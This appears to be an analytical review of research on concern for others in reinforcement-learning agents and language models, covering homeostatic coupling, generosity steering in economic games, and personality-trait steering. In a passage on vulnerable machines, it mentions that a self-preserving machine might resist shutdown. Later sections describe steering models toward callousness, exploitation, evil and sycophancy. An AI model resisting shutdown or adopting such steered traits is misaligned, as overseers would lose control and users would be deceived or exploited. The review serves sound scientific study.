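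McKee and colleagues credit diversity for the better results of the mixed populations. That may be right, but they did not train a uniform population with every agent at a target of 75°, so the lower average could also explain the difference. They did train both mixed and uniform populations at an average of 45°, where the mixed ones did only slightly better and results varied a good deal between runs.

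### Does concern cost the agent anything?

The added term greatly increased the group's reward, but its effect on an individual's reward depends on the other agents. Within two of the successful mixed populations, agents with higher targets cleaned more of the river and were more likely to leave the last apple in a patch. They also tended to earn less relative to other players. Hughes and colleagues describe their guilty agents as "quite exploitable", and cooperation in Cleanup required a whole group of them. A lone selfish agent among altruists would probably earn the most.

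The recent paper *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* also reports that the most productive arrangements often leave one agent with almost nothing. One remedy is to keep a ledger of which agent has been ahead in earlier episodes and give less weight to that agent's gains. In Escape Room, a game in which some agents must take a penalty to pull a lever so that others can leave, the ledger led agents to share the job of pulling it.

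Concern for others can lower an agent's score without making it worse at planning or learning. An agent that cleans the river all day may score low and still be doing exactly what its reward function rewards.

### Seeing a need and sharing it

People with psychopathy often know roughly what others feel without being moved by it. Yoshida and Man (2024), in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, built agents that differ in just this way. Each agent has an energy level and earns reward by moving it towards a set point:

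reward = deficit before − deficit after

A constant then scales the result. In the simplest environment, one agent has food and can eat it or pass it to a partner that can do nothing for itself. Eating guarantees high energy, while an agent that starts a step with high energy and doesn't eat has a 10% chance of dropping to low. The deficit is about 0.05 at high energy and 3 at low energy.

Some agents could observe their partner's energy but had a reward based only on their own. They practically never learned to share, and neither did agents that couldn't observe it. Yoshida and Man then coupled the two bodies by changing the deficit to

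deficit = own deficit + 0.5 × partner's deficit.

Agents with this coupling fed their partner, and both stayed alive for long periods. Agents that could also see the partner's energy passed food mainly when that energy was low, while the others passed food often, whether or not the partner needed it. Coupling was also necessary in two larger environments where agents had to fetch and carry the food.

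The expected payoffs explain most of this. Suppose the agent with the food has high energy and its partner has low energy. Passing the food gives the agent a 10% chance of losing about 2.9, an expected loss of 0.3. An uncoupled agent gains nothing in return, so it eats. A coupled agent gains half of 2.9, or about 1.5, for a net gain of 1.2. If the partner already has high energy, passing the food only removes the partner's 10% risk, which is worth about 0.15 to the coupled agent, so eating is better.

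An episode ends if either agent goes hungry for too long, but this gives a well-fed selfish agent no reason to keep its partner alive. The reward is for improvement, so an agent that stays well fed earns nothing more by living longer.

Coupling is calculated here in the same way as an ordinary reward term, although it sounds more like a feeling. The coupled agents have a w_self of 1 and a w_other of 0.5, like agent A in the first section. The experiment clearly shows that knowing about a need doesn't produce concern in this kind of agent, but the coupled agents' concern came from a weight the designers set.

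*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) gave agents a more realistic way to learn about their partner's state. Each agent sees an outward expression of its partner's state, a little like a facial expression, instead of reading the partner's energy directly. The agent learns to infer its own state from its own expression, then applies what it has learned to its partner. Helping still required coupling. In the environment where the agent had to carry food, uncoupled pairs survived for about 350 steps and coupled pairs for 2,100 to 2,800. Oddly, coupled pairs survived for more than 1,100 steps even if the agent had never learned to read expressions. Yoshida and Man don't have a firm explanation. Perhaps even a random reading of the partner's expression changes when the partner eats, which would sometimes reward feeding it.

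The agents in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) do something similar in Cleanup and Harvest. Each learns to predict its own rewards, then uses the prediction to estimate what it would have earned in another agent's place. It uses these estimates to calculate inequity aversion or another social term. With inequity aversion in Cleanup, these agents produced more than agents that received the others' true rewards, and the worst-off agent ended up with more than twice as much. The method is most accurate when all agents value the same things, because each judges another's situation by its own preferences. These results weaken the objection that artificial concern depends on unrealistic access to other agents' rewards.

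*Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation* (Sanyal, 2026) examines the coupling result in a hand-written, untrained controller. The controller plans by predicting its own internal state, which a partner's distress can disturb. In a corridor with food at one end and the partner at the other, the coupled agent fetched food and gave it to the partner. The agent finished with an energy of 0.61, compared with 0.75 for an agent that kept the food, while the partner finished with 0.27 instead of 0.02. Disconnecting the coupling, or giving it false information about the partner, stopped the helping, and the agent went back to feeding itself.

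This is a much cleaner single dissociation than any brain injury provides, because nothing else in the controller changed. A designer can easily build the converse by setting the weight on an agent's own reward to zero and keeping the weight on its partner's. Concern and self-interest are thus separable in artificial agents whenever the designer writes separate weights for them. Sanyal also found that when moving and staying alive used more energy, none of the coupling strengths tested led to a rescue, so a lack of helping doesn't always mean a lack of concern.

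### Would vulnerable machines care?

Several neuroscientists want to use this idea to make AI safer. Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023) argue that AI which only recognises or performs emotion will tend towards sociopathic behaviour, and that preventing this requires machines with empathy and a vulnerability of their own. Crable's *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?* describes an earlier plan by Kingson Man and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, who says an empathic AI must act "as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself". The machine would treat certain internal variables as its health and try to keep them in balance, which bad actions would upset and good ones would restore.

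The experiments support the last part of this proposal more than the rest. Yoshida and Man's uncoupled agents were vulnerable, since they could starve, but they still let their partners starve. Linking agents to their partners' bodies changed this behavior.

*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges the coupling result but suggests that vulnerability could lead to care indirectly. A machine that can break down permanently has a reason to keep its options open. Other agents can widen those options by sharing resources and information, or narrow them by competing. Over a long enough period, the machine should therefore benefit from keeping others capable and well. It may also come to model reliable partners as extensions of itself.

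One of Yoshida and Man's environments comes close to testing this. Two agents roamed a field, and either could have an accident that left it unable to move until the other brought food. A selfish agent had some reason to keep a potential rescuer alive, yet uncoupled agents didn't learn to help. However, each agent had an accident only about once in 2,000 steps, and the training discounted future rewards so steeply that a reward 100 steps away counted about a third as much as an immediate one. Christov-Moore and colleagues' idea concerns agents with much longer horizons, so this result doesn't refute it.

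A harder problem is how such machines would treat people who have nothing to offer them. Christov-Moore and colleagues mention care of the elderly as a use for the machines, but a frail patient may do little for a robot's future options. If the robot helps only because helping protects it, its w_other is still zero. The researchers also accept that a machine that tries to preserve itself might resist being shut down, but reply that a powerful machine with no stake in the world could be more dangerous. That is possible, but vulnerability alone looks like a way of raising w_self. *Artificial consciousness*, a review of related proposals, adds the concern that a conscious machine might suffer, and describes a call for a moratorium on such research until 2050.

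### Telling concern from cooperation that pays

Agents with no social term in their reward can learn to cooperate if their partners respond to what they do. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) describes an older method in which an agent learns both a cooperative and a selfish policy and switches between them based on its partner's behavior. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) reports cooperation among self-interested agents that account for their partners' learning.

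In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and Nasser (2026) found that agents can learn to cooperate without even this special design. They trained agents against a wide variety of partners, which taught the agents to adapt to each new partner during play. An agent that adapts can be extorted, because a partner can behave in ways that make giving in the best response. When two agents can extort each other, the pressure pushes them towards cooperation. This cooperation comes from mutual extortion and doesn't require either agent to be concerned for the other.

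To test for concern for others, an experimenter needs a situation in which helping can't benefit the helper. Hughes and colleagues based one on the Dictator Game. Two agents are in separate rooms, and all the apples are in the first agent's room. That agent can press a button that sends every apple it hasn't eaten to the other room. Selfish agents had no reason to press the button and didn't learn to. Guilty agents pressed it significantly more often, although doing so could only reduce the number of apples they ate.

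| Situation | Can helping pay the helper? | Did agents rewarded only for themselves help? |
|---|---|---|
| Wolfpack | Yes, through the joint bonus | Yes, when the bonus was large |
| Cleanup | Yes, but letting others clean pays better | Too little to keep apples growing |
| Weis and colleagues' varied partners | Yes, because partners respond | Yes |
| Button that gives apples away | No | No |
| Food sharing with a passive partner | No | Almost never |

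This pattern is what we would expect if such agents are ruthless unless someone designs them otherwise, but it is weaker evidence for that view than it may appear, because training in the last two situations discourages helping. An agent that gives its food away earns less, so it learns to give less often. Almost any working learning program would become selfish in those situations.

Researchers can also try to estimate concern without building a special test. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) infers a numerical level of altruism for each agent from its behaviour. The method assumes that agents act almost optimally, so an agent that tries to help but does it badly could be scored as indifferent. It also assumes that an agent is equally altruistic towards everyone.

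A better test would reward agents only for their own points in games where cooperation earns more points, such as Wolfpack with a large bonus, then switch off learning and give them the button. Most agents would probably ignore it or press it at random. But if agents from cooperative games gave away more apples than agents from competitive ones, and did so mainly when the other agent had none, training for self-interest would have produced something like concern as a by-product.

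## Steering language models between generosity and selfishness

Unlike the reinforcement learning agents, language models have no designer-written term for concern for others, but activation steering can clearly change how much a model gives away. It is harder to tell whether steering changes concern for others, self-interest, or something else, such as a preference for equal shares.

### A generous direction in Llama

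In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, play the Dictator Game with $100. The model had to answer with a single whole number. The researchers took the valid amounts among its ten most likely next words and averaged them, weighted by probability, so they didn't need a second model to interpret the answers.

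Llama gave away 46.4% by default, much more than the average of about 28% that people give. Zhang and colleagues then changed one word of the instructions, calling the model either a "generous" or a "selfish" decision maker. It gave 49.1% when called generous and 22.1% when called selfish.

The researchers subtracted the model's activity under the selfish prompt from its activity under the generous one, and measured how far the difference pointed along each sparse autoencoder feature. Some features might respond only to a particular wording, so they repeated this with eight more pairs of prompts that changed the sum of money, the phrasing or the adjectives. They kept features that were among the strongest in every pair and always pointed the same way, and selected the top 2,048, about 0.024% of the total. Most were around the twentieth of the model's 32 layers.

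A feature can differ between two prompts without affecting the answer. Zhang and colleagues tested whether chosen features affected the answer by activation patching. They ran the model on one prompt while replacing those features' values with the ones recorded on the other. Putting values from the generous prompt into the selfish run increased giving, and the reverse reduced it.

They also sorted the features by the tasks that activate them. Some were relatively more active on quick judgements, such as whether a film review is positive, and others on problems that need several steps of reasoning, such as school mathematics. Under the generous prompt, patching the 328 reasoning features with their values from the selfish prompt cut giving by 10.3 percentage points, more than a third of the gap between the two prompts. Patching the quick-judgement features cut it by 1.0 point, and patching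 a random sample of the unclassified features cut it by 0.6. Features that promote words about strategy, such as "zero" and "split", also had a large effect on giving, while features that promote emotional words had little.

Zhang and colleagues compare this with theories in which people need self-control to override selfish impulses. A more mundane explanation is that the feature affects the small calculation of dividing $100. "Zero" and "50" are both possible answers, and a feature that makes "50" more likely will raise giving from a low level whether or not it has anything to do with other people.

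Their next experiment partly addresses this. They combined the reasoning and quick-judgement features into a steering vector and added it while the model read a neutral prompt. Adding it moved Dictator Game gifts towards an equal split, and subtracting it moved them towards zero. They then used the same vector in other games, including the Trust Game, where an investor sends part of $100 to another player, who receives three times that amount and may return some. Llama invested 16.4% of the money without steering, 43.2% with generous steering and 2.8% with selfish steering. Steering made a negligible difference on three arithmetic puzzles with tempting wrong answers, so the vector doesn't simply push numbers up or down. It could still push the model towards equal splits, which the puzzles don't test because they contain nothing to split.

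### Concern or fairness?

In the two-weight formula, an agent with w_other above w_self gives everything away, but strong steering towards generosity moved Llama only towards an equal split.

The Ultimatum Game gives better evidence. One player proposes how to divide $100, and if the other rejects the offer, both get nothing. Steering Llama toward generosity raised the smallest offer it would accept as the responder. Concern for the proposer can't explain this. Accepting a $20 offer is worth 20 × w_self + 80 × w_other and rejecting it is worth nothing, so raising w_other only makes accepting more attractive. The envy term that Hughes and colleagues gave their agents explains it. With an α of 0.5, the same offer is worth 20 − 0.5 × (80 − 20) = −10, so the responder should refuse.

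*Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (Fan, Murugan and colleagues, 2026) treats accepting smaller offers in this game as altruistic, whereas generous steering in Zhang and colleagues' experiment made the responder demand more. Fan and colleagues trained a steering direction for a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, by labelling accepted offers "high altruism" and rejected ones "low altruism". By default the model accepted offers above about 30 out of 100, and steering could set the threshold between roughly 30 and 60. A completely selfish responder would also accept almost any offer, so a low threshold isn't good evidence of concern for others either.

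The Public Goods Game is a somewhat better test. Llama and three other players each had $20, and every dollar put in a shared pot paid 50 cents to each of the four. Contributing a dollar cost Llama 50 cents and gave the others $1.50 between them. A selfish player contributes nothing, while a player whose w_other is more than a third of its w_self contributes everything. Steering Llama toward generosity raised contributions, but a habit of picking the middle of the range could have the same effect.

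### Steering through a persona

*Computational Basis of Large Language Models’ Decision Making in Social Simulation* (Ma, 2026) used the same Llama model but steered altruism less directly. Ma told the model it was a man or a woman of a certain age and tried to change how much the persona's sex affected its giving. Each player started with $20. The model could give money to the other player and, in some trials, could instead take up to $20 from them.

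Ma computed the direction from "male" to "female" in the model's activity, removed its overlap with age and the other variables, and kept the part that lay along the direction from giving nothing to giving $10. Ma then added this vector at 31 layers and 61 strengths, for a total of 1,891 combinations. The persona's sex had a statistically significant effect on whether the model gave anything in 320 of them. Female personas gave more often in 315 of those 320, even when Ma had steered away from "female". Steering strength was almost uncorrelated with the size of the effect.

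Ma attributes this to complex interactions inside the model. It seems more likely that steering didn't change the persona's effect at all. Ma added the same vector for male and female personas, which should change how often both give but not the gap between them. Female personas were already slightly more likely to give before any steering, though not significantly so. If that small gap was real and steering didn't change it, sampling error would make roughly a fifth of the 1,891 tests significant, nearly all in the same direction, which is close to the 17% that were significant.

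Ma's experiment is therefore much weaker evidence that steering can control prosocial choices than the smooth response Zhang and colleagues found. As a useful check, Ma also asked the model after each choice how much money each player would end up with. Before steering, it answered correctly in only 571 of 1,000 trials. A model this small often can't work out how its choice affects the other player, so it is risky to describe the choice as concern.

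### Generous words and generous choices in Qwen

Sun and Zhang (a different Zhang) built their altruism vector for Qwen 2.5-7B from moral dilemmas, so the games tested whether it also worked in a new setting. In the Dictator Game, Qwen gave $15 on average without steering and up to $55 with a steering strength (β) of 3. With steering, it also used the word "kind" in its explanations about once per response, having hardly used it before.

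Steering toward selfishness had much less effect. Gifts fell slightly as β went down to −2. Below −2, the model started offering more in both the Dictator Game and the Ultimatum Game, even though its explanations had become more selfish. At a β of −3, it used the word "utility" 1.5 times per response in the Dictator Game, compared with 0.2 times without steering.

The model's words and choices also diverged under positive steering. In the Apology Game, the model has cost another player $100 and decides how much to pay in compensation. Raising β from 0 to 5 tripled the altruism ratings of its responses but increased the payment by only half. Sun and Zhang also steered Qwen towards forgiveness in Trust Games where the other player had earlier kept everything. Qwen wrote about rebuilding confidence, and its responses got higher ratings for forgiveness, but it sent around $30, less than it sent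 without steering.

Another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, produced these ratings, and it had also selected the examples that Sun and Zhang used to build the vectors. Some of the increase may therefore only show that the vectors capture what GPT-4.1-mini labels as altruistic or forgiving language. The amounts of money are less susceptible to this problem, although GPT-4.1-mini also extracted them from the text. Sending $30 to someone who cheated you is not obviously unforgiving, because how much to send depends on how much you expect back as well as on goodwill.

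Sun and Zhang tried to separate the model's own behaviour from its expectations of others. They built another vector for how altruistic the model expects others to be, and rewrote the games so that the model had to predict what the other player would do. This vector changed the predictions more than the vector for the model's own altruism did. The two vectors overlapped, but Sun and Zhang could steer behaviour and expectations partly separately.

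When the other player can respond, a model's expectations can affect how much it gives. In Zhang and colleagues' Trust Game, a completely selfish investor should send everything if it expects to get back more than a third of the tripled sum. The rise in Llama's investment from 16.4% to 43.2% could therefore reflect more trust, more concern or both. The Dictator Game avoids this problem because the recipient can't respond. But both teams' experiments used single decisions between strangers, so they can't show whether a steered model would keep giving to a partner who never gave anything back.

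### One axis or two?

Sun and Zhang suggest that steering away from altruism had little effect because altruism and selfishness lie along different directions in the model, so removing altruism wouldn't add selfishness. They also mention the simpler possibility that Qwen is selfish by default. Its unprompted responses looked much like its responses to selfish instructions, and a model that gives $15 has little room to give less.

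Llama's Dictator Game results fit the simpler explanation. Llama started near an equal split, and the word "generous" raised its giving by only 2.7 points, while "selfish" lowered it by 24.3. Qwen showed the opposite asymmetry, as we would expect if each model had more room to move away from the limit it started near.

A low starting point probably explains some, but not all, of Qwen's asymmetry. In the Trust Game, Llama started at 16.4%, about where Qwen starts in the Dictator Game, and selfish steering still cut its investment to 2.8%. Percentage points make changes near zero look small, so it helps to use log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share given. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (Hunter, Terry and colleagues, 2026) scores traits on a scale of this kind for the same reason. On this scale, Llama's investment rose by 1.36 with generous steering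 and fell by 1.92 with selfish steering. Qwen's gift rose by 1.94 when it went from $15 to $55. An equally large fall would have reduced it from $15 to about $2.50, but Sun and Zhang saw only a slight decrease.

Neither explanation accounts for Qwen offering more under strong negative steering. Confusion might explain the increase, since Qwen became less coherent under strong steering. A model that picks an amount at random between $0 and $100 offers $50 on average, so random answers would raise any average below $50.

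Llama's smooth response in both directions could come from either one axis or two. Suppose a generous prompt adds one unit of activity along a concern direction, and a selfish prompt adds one unit along an unrelated self-interest direction. Subtracting the selfish prompt's activity from the generous prompt's gives a vector with +1 unit of concern and −1 unit of self-interest. Adding this vector raises concern and lowers self-interest, and subtracting it does the reverse, so giving would rise and fall as it would with a single axis.

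The same reasoning makes Sun and Zhang's result hard to explain. They also subtracted selfish responses from altruistic ones, so negative steering should have added some selfishness even if concern and selfishness have separate directions. It would not have done so if the selfish instructions barely changed Qwen's activity, because the vector would then contain almost only concern. That is plausible given how selfish Qwen was by default, so its starting point may have affected the vector as well as how far giving could fall.

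I think fine-tuning experiments by Hunter and colleagues make it somewhat more likely that generosity and selfishness are two separate directions. In an early version, they trained 24 copies of a small Qwen model, each to show a different trait, and measured how training shifted the model's internal activity. No two shifts pointed in opposite directions, largely because all the training had a common effect. After they removed that effect, the shifts for caring about humans and acquiring resources were no more opposed than those for a random pair of traits. In later tests of behaviour on three models, power-seeking and resource acquisition belonged mainly to one group of traits, and caring about the user to another. If they lay on a single axis, they would have belonged to the same group with opposite signs. However, wanting resources isn't quite the same as valuing one's own payoff.

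### An experiment that would decide

A first step would be to find a neutral wording that makes Qwen give about $40 without steering, so that its gift has room to fall, and then apply the same negative vector. This should be feasible because unsteered giving varies with the set-up. The same Llama model gave 46% in Zhang and colleagues' game and about 32% in Ma's. *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) tests each model with several neutral versions of the instructions to estimate its giving more reliably. Letting the model take money, as Ma did, would also allow its gift to fall below zero. If Qwen's gift then fell sharply, the low starting point was the main problem, but if it hardly moved, the vector probably contains little selfishness.

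Counting the directions requires separate vectors for concern and self-interest. Both teams used what *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (2026) calls "bipolar" vectors, which compare a trait with its opposite. The "unipolar" versions, which compare it with its absence, would be

concern vector = mean activity under "generous" − mean activity under a neutral word

self-interest vector = mean activity under "selfish" − mean activity under the same neutral word.

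The neutral prompt should also assign a role, such as "careful decision maker". Otherwise both vectors will include the effect of being given any role, which would make them look more alike than they are. The selfish prompts should avoid spite, which is a negative w_other rather than a low one. *MetaSteer* (2026) makes a similar distinction by steering models towards prosocial, "proself" and antisocial behaviour as three separate targets.

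Asking a model to divide money reveals only the ratio of the weights it puts on its own gain and on someone else's. The experimenter should instead offer the model tedious work that earns points either for itself or for someone else, and vary how much work each point takes. The experimenter would first have to check that the work counts as effort for the model, by showing that the model turns down more work as the reward shrinks. The two views predict different results in this experiment.

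| Measurement | One axis | Two separate directions |
|---|---|---|
| Angle between the two vectors | Close to 180° | Close to 90° |
| Adding the concern vector | More work for others, less for itself | More work for others, about the same for itself |
| Adding the self-interest vector | More work for itself, less for others | More work for itself, about the same for others |

The vectors' effect on the model's work matters more than the angle between them, because two vectors at right angles could still affect the same choices through later layers. If each vector changed only one kind of work, concern and self-interest would be separable in both directions in that model. No study has yet shown this in people.

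## Steering one personality trait and measuring the others

Sharing games show how much money a steered model gives away, but little about what else has changed. A model that becomes more selfish might also become more deceitful or worse at reading people. Several teams have therefore steered one personality trait and scored the model on others. Their results differ considerably, partly because personality traits are hard to measure in a language model.

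### Callousness without deception?

In *Exploitation Without Deception*, Berg and Lulla (2026) tried to induce Dark Triad traits in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They had the model respond to 140 questionnaire items, once as a manipulative and entitled character and once as a kind and honest one. They then looked for the sparse autoencoder features whose activity differed most between the two sets of responses. The top three were labeled "manipulation and control", "disregard for societal expectations" and "acting without consequences".

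Berg and Lulla turned these features up and gave the model an empathy questionnaire, 12 everyday situations, 20 moral dilemmas and a game about honest advice. They ran everything five times. Every answer outside the game was a single digit from 1 to 5. For comparison, they turned the same features down, turned up three others found by searching the labels for words such as "narcissistic", and told an unsteered model that it was deeply Machiavellian.

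| Measure | Unsteered | Features up | Features down | Features found by label | Machiavellian prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive empathy | 3.92 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 3.80 | 4.27 |
| Callousness | 1.77 | 3.73 | 2.10 | 3.00 | 5.00 |
| Enjoying others' suffering | 1.25 | 2.33 | 1.17 | 1.93 | 4.42 |
| Antisocial choices in everyday situations | 1.38 | 2.15 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 4.83 |
| Accepts serious harm for little benefit | 20% | 48% | 40% | 46% | 40% |

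Turning up the features made the model describe itself as much more callous but only slightly worse at understanding emotions. In the everyday situations, it became more exploitative and aggressive, but its answers to two questions about deception didn't change. Berg and Lulla conclude that exploitation and deception may depend on separable pathways.

They report an effect size of 10.62 for the everyday situations, which is enormous by the standards of psychology, where 0.8 counts as large. The formula is

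d = (mean with steering − mean without steering) / standard deviation.

The standard deviation here describes how much one model's average varied when it answered the same questions five times, which was less than 0.1. In a study of people, it usually describes how much people differ from one another. The actual rise was 0.77 on a scale from 1 to 5, about a fifth of the range. Making the model's answers less random would shrink the standard deviation further and push d towards infinity, even if steering changed the answers no more than before. Berg and Lulla had also chosen the number of features and the steering strength partly by testing them on these same situations.

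The same formula gives a d of about 10 for the fall in cognitive empathy, which Berg and Lulla describe as intact. Comparing the changes themselves is fairer. Callousness changed nearly five times as much as cognitive empathy. This resembles the human pattern, in which psychopathy impairs both cognitive and affective empathy, but affective empathy more.

However, the questionnaire records the model's own rating of how well it recognises emotions, and doesn't test whether it can. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) found that giving language models a persona reliably changed how they described themselves, but not how they behaved on tests of risk-taking and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). An experimenter could test whether steering left Llama's cognitive empathy intact by having the steered model read stories and work out what the characters feel.

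### Was deception really unaffected?

In the advice game, the model is shown what two options would pay itself and a trusting partner, and then tells the partner which option is better. Its answers were identical in every condition, including under the Machiavellian prompt. In one of their checks, Berg and Lulla swapped the payoffs of the two options, and the model still recommended option B. This suggests that its answers didn't vary because they don't depend on who gains. If so, the game can't measure how readily it lies.

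The two questions about deception are more informative because a prompt can raise their scores. They ask whether the model would let a colleague take the blame for something and whether it would hide a car's defect from a buyer. Both scores stayed at 1 under steering, but they must have risen under the Machiavellian prompt, since an average of 4.83 over 12 questions puts the total only two points below the maximum.

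But the steered model did become more dishonest in other ways. Its willingness to let a misunderstanding continue when the model benefited from it rose from 2.0 to 3.6, and its willingness to claim credit for a team's work rose from 2 to 4. It also began to endorse hiding a sexually transmitted disease from a partner. Berg and Lulla class the misunderstanding as exploitation and the claim of credit as grandiosity, but both involve misleading someone. Steering seems to have made the model more accepting of some kinds of dishonesty but not others.

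The results on the moral dilemmas are harder to interpret. Acceptance of harm for little benefit more than doubled when Berg and Lulla turned the features up, but it also doubled when they turned them down, so much of the increase may come from disturbing the model in either direction. The everyday situations don't have this problem, because neither turning the features down nor using the features found by label had a clear effect there.

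Berg and Lulla also tested each feature alone. The manipulation feature increased exploitation without affecting aggression, while the "acting without consequences" feature increased aggression and made the model more willing to ignore bullying. This is some evidence for separate mechanisms, though only two or three questions measured each kind of behaviour. In their figures, the three features together produced a rise of 0.77, less than the 0.85 total of their separate rises, although Berg and Lulla report that the combined effect was larger.

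None of these measures isolates self-interest. Berg and Lulla found the features using a manipulative character who was both indifferent to others and entitled. A low w_other, a high w_self or both could therefore explain the results, as with Dark Triad scores in people.

### Persona vectors

Most researchers who steer personality build a vector for the trait directly. In Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen and colleagues automated this process so that it needs only a trait's name and description. Their program writes prompts that encourage or discourage the trait, then builds a steering vector, or persona vector, from the model's responses. They focused on evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making up facts), and tested their vectors on two small models. Adding a trait's vector made the model show that trait. The vectors also became active before the model began to answer,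 so the researchers could predict whether the answer would show the trait.

Fine-tuning models on wrong answers to mathematics problems made them more evil, more sycophantic and more prone to hallucination. *Persona vectors* reports that changes in a trait after fine-tuning were strongly correlated with shifts in the model's activity along that trait's vector.

The researchers could also predict these changes before training. For each training question, they compared the answer in the training data with the answer the model would have given, and measured how far the difference in the model's activity between the two pointed along the persona vector. Training on datasets with larger differences in that direction produced more of the trait. In a large collection of real conversations, this method identified requests for romantic roleplay as likely to increase sycophancy, which human readers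 might not have expected.

Three bad traits that rise together under one kind of training are bundled with respect to that training, but their vectors don't necessarily overlap. Chen and colleagues leave open whether traits with correlated vectors tend to appear together.

They also found that whether a trait can be separated from competence depends on the intervention. Subtracting a bad trait's vector from a fine-tuned model reduced the trait but also lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test. When the researchers instead added the vector during fine-tuning, the model could fit the training data without needing to acquire the trait. Less of the trait remained once they removed the vector, and the model lost little or no competence.

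### Interference between the Big Five

Psychologists often describe personality with the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Agreeableness, which includes compassion and cooperation, is the closest to concern for others. Conscientiousness covers being organised, reliable and persistent, so it has more to do with competence.

Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026), in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, built a steering vector for each of five personality traits in Llama-3-8B and a Mistral model of the same size. They steered the models towards and away from one trait at a time and asked them interview questions. GPT-4o-mini scored the answers from 1 to 5 on all five traits. For each scored trait, the effect of steering is the score after steering towards the chosen trait minus the score after steering away from it, so it ranges from −4 to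 4.

Steering Llama's agreeableness changed that trait by 3.3 and conscientiousness by 2.8. One obvious explanation is that the vectors for the two traits overlap. Overlap is usually measured by the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025), an earlier paper from the same group, found a cosine of 0.33 between agreeableness and conscientiousness and −0.55 between agreeableness and neuroticism.

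Bhandari and colleagues tried several ways of removing this overlap. The strictest adjusts all five vectors together until they are at right angles. Afterwards, steering had these effects on Llama:

| Trait steered | Agreeableness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Openness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 3.7 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 2.9 | −3.1 |
| Conscientiousness | 2.6 | 2.9 | −1.1 | 1.4 | −2.0 |
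| Extraversion | 1.3 | −0.4 | 3.0 | 1.9 | −2.5 |
| Openness | 2.7 | 1.9 | 3.0 | 2.9 | −3.0 |
| Neuroticism | −3.1 | −2.5 | −1.6 | −1.4 | 3.3 |

After the adjustment, the largest side effect of each vector was between 83% and 103% of its intended effect, hardly less than before. If the traits were independent, all the side effects would be close to zero. Looking only at the largest of four side effects exaggerates the problem somewhat, but even the average side effect was at least half the size of the intended one. The adjustment also made the models' answers less fluent.

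Steering Llama towards either agreeableness or conscientiousness made it seem higher in the other trait too. In Mistral, steering conscientiousness moved agreeableness by 2.00, but steering agreeableness moved conscientiousness by only 0.56, so the link evidently depends on the model. In Llama, concern for others looks bundled with something close to competence, but the result reflects only how conscientious the answers sounded, and a model that sounds organised may not be any better at its work.

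Bhandari and colleagues suggest that steering moves a model along a broad social axis rather than along a single trait. Most of the results fit this, since the socially desirable traits tend to rise together while neuroticism falls. But two other explanations would produce a similar pattern. The judge may rate a pleasant answer favorably on every trait, as human raters often do. Strong steering away from a trait also made some answers much less fluent, and a garbled answer could easily seem careless, unfriendly and anxious at once. Steering with random vectors of the same strength would help rule out lost fluency as the cause.

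In *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found much less interference between traits. They made a model more outgoing by a fixed amount and then varied its compassion. Agreeableness ranged from 85 to 98 on a 100-point scale, while extraversion stayed between 84 and 86. Agreeableness started at 91, so the test covered only fairly small changes in it. In another test, a vector for nervousness raised nervousness by 84 points and carelessness by 15. The two teams used different judges and steering methods, and it is unclear which difference matters most.

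A more basic drawback of the Big Five is that they treat compassion and self-interest as opposite ends of agreeableness, so a single agreeableness score can't show whether a model has a lot of both. Feng and colleagues built a separate vector for each end, but the one for self-interest barely worked. At double strength it raised self-interest from 7.7 to 20.8, while the vector for carelessness raised carelessness from 2.8 to 96.2. The self-interest vector therefore can't show how a larger increase in self-interest would affect compassion. They think safety training makes models resist selfishness, which would also fit Sun and Zhang's trouble making Qwen less generous in games. The resistance is not universal, though, because Feng and colleagues' method produced a strongly antagonistic Llama model on another personality test.

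### Why right angles don't guarantee independence

A 2025 NeurIPS workshop paper, *Persona Trait Independence in Activation Steering Depends on Framework Design*, compared sets of trait vectors in three model families. It used effective rank, which estimates how many independent directions a set of vectors covers. Five vectors at right angles have 100% of the possible rank, while five copies of one vector have 20%. Vectors for the Big Five traits and for the Myers-Briggs personality types had 97–99%, and vectors for an improvised list of traits had 85%.

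This can be consistent with the overlap that Bhandari and colleagues found, because effective rank can stay high when vectors overlap. By its usual definition, two vectors 63° apart score 97%. The comparison between the lists is more informative. Psychologists designed the Big Five to describe traits that vary fairly independently in people, while an improvised list may include several names for nearly the same thing. Vectors for the Dark Triad would probably overlap in any model, because callousness is part of the definition of all three traits.

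The workshop paper agrees with Bhandari and colleagues that making the vectors orthogonal, meaning at right angles, hardly changes behaviour. A toy example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model's activity consists of three numbers, x, y and z, and its later layers turn them into behaviour as follows:

kindness = x + 0.8y

diligence = 0.8x + y

The steering vectors for kindness, (1, 0, 0), and diligence, (0, 1, 0), are at right angles, so they have no overlap to remove. Adding the kindness vector raises kindness by 1 but also raises diligence by 0.8, because of how later layers use the activations.

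Vectors that overlap can also have independent effects. Suppose instead that kindness equals x, diligence equals y, and nothing depends on z. The vector (1, 0, 1) then changes only kindness and (0, 1, 1) changes only diligence, although they are 60° apart. Replacing the second vector with (0, 1, −1) makes the angle 120° but leaves the effects the same.

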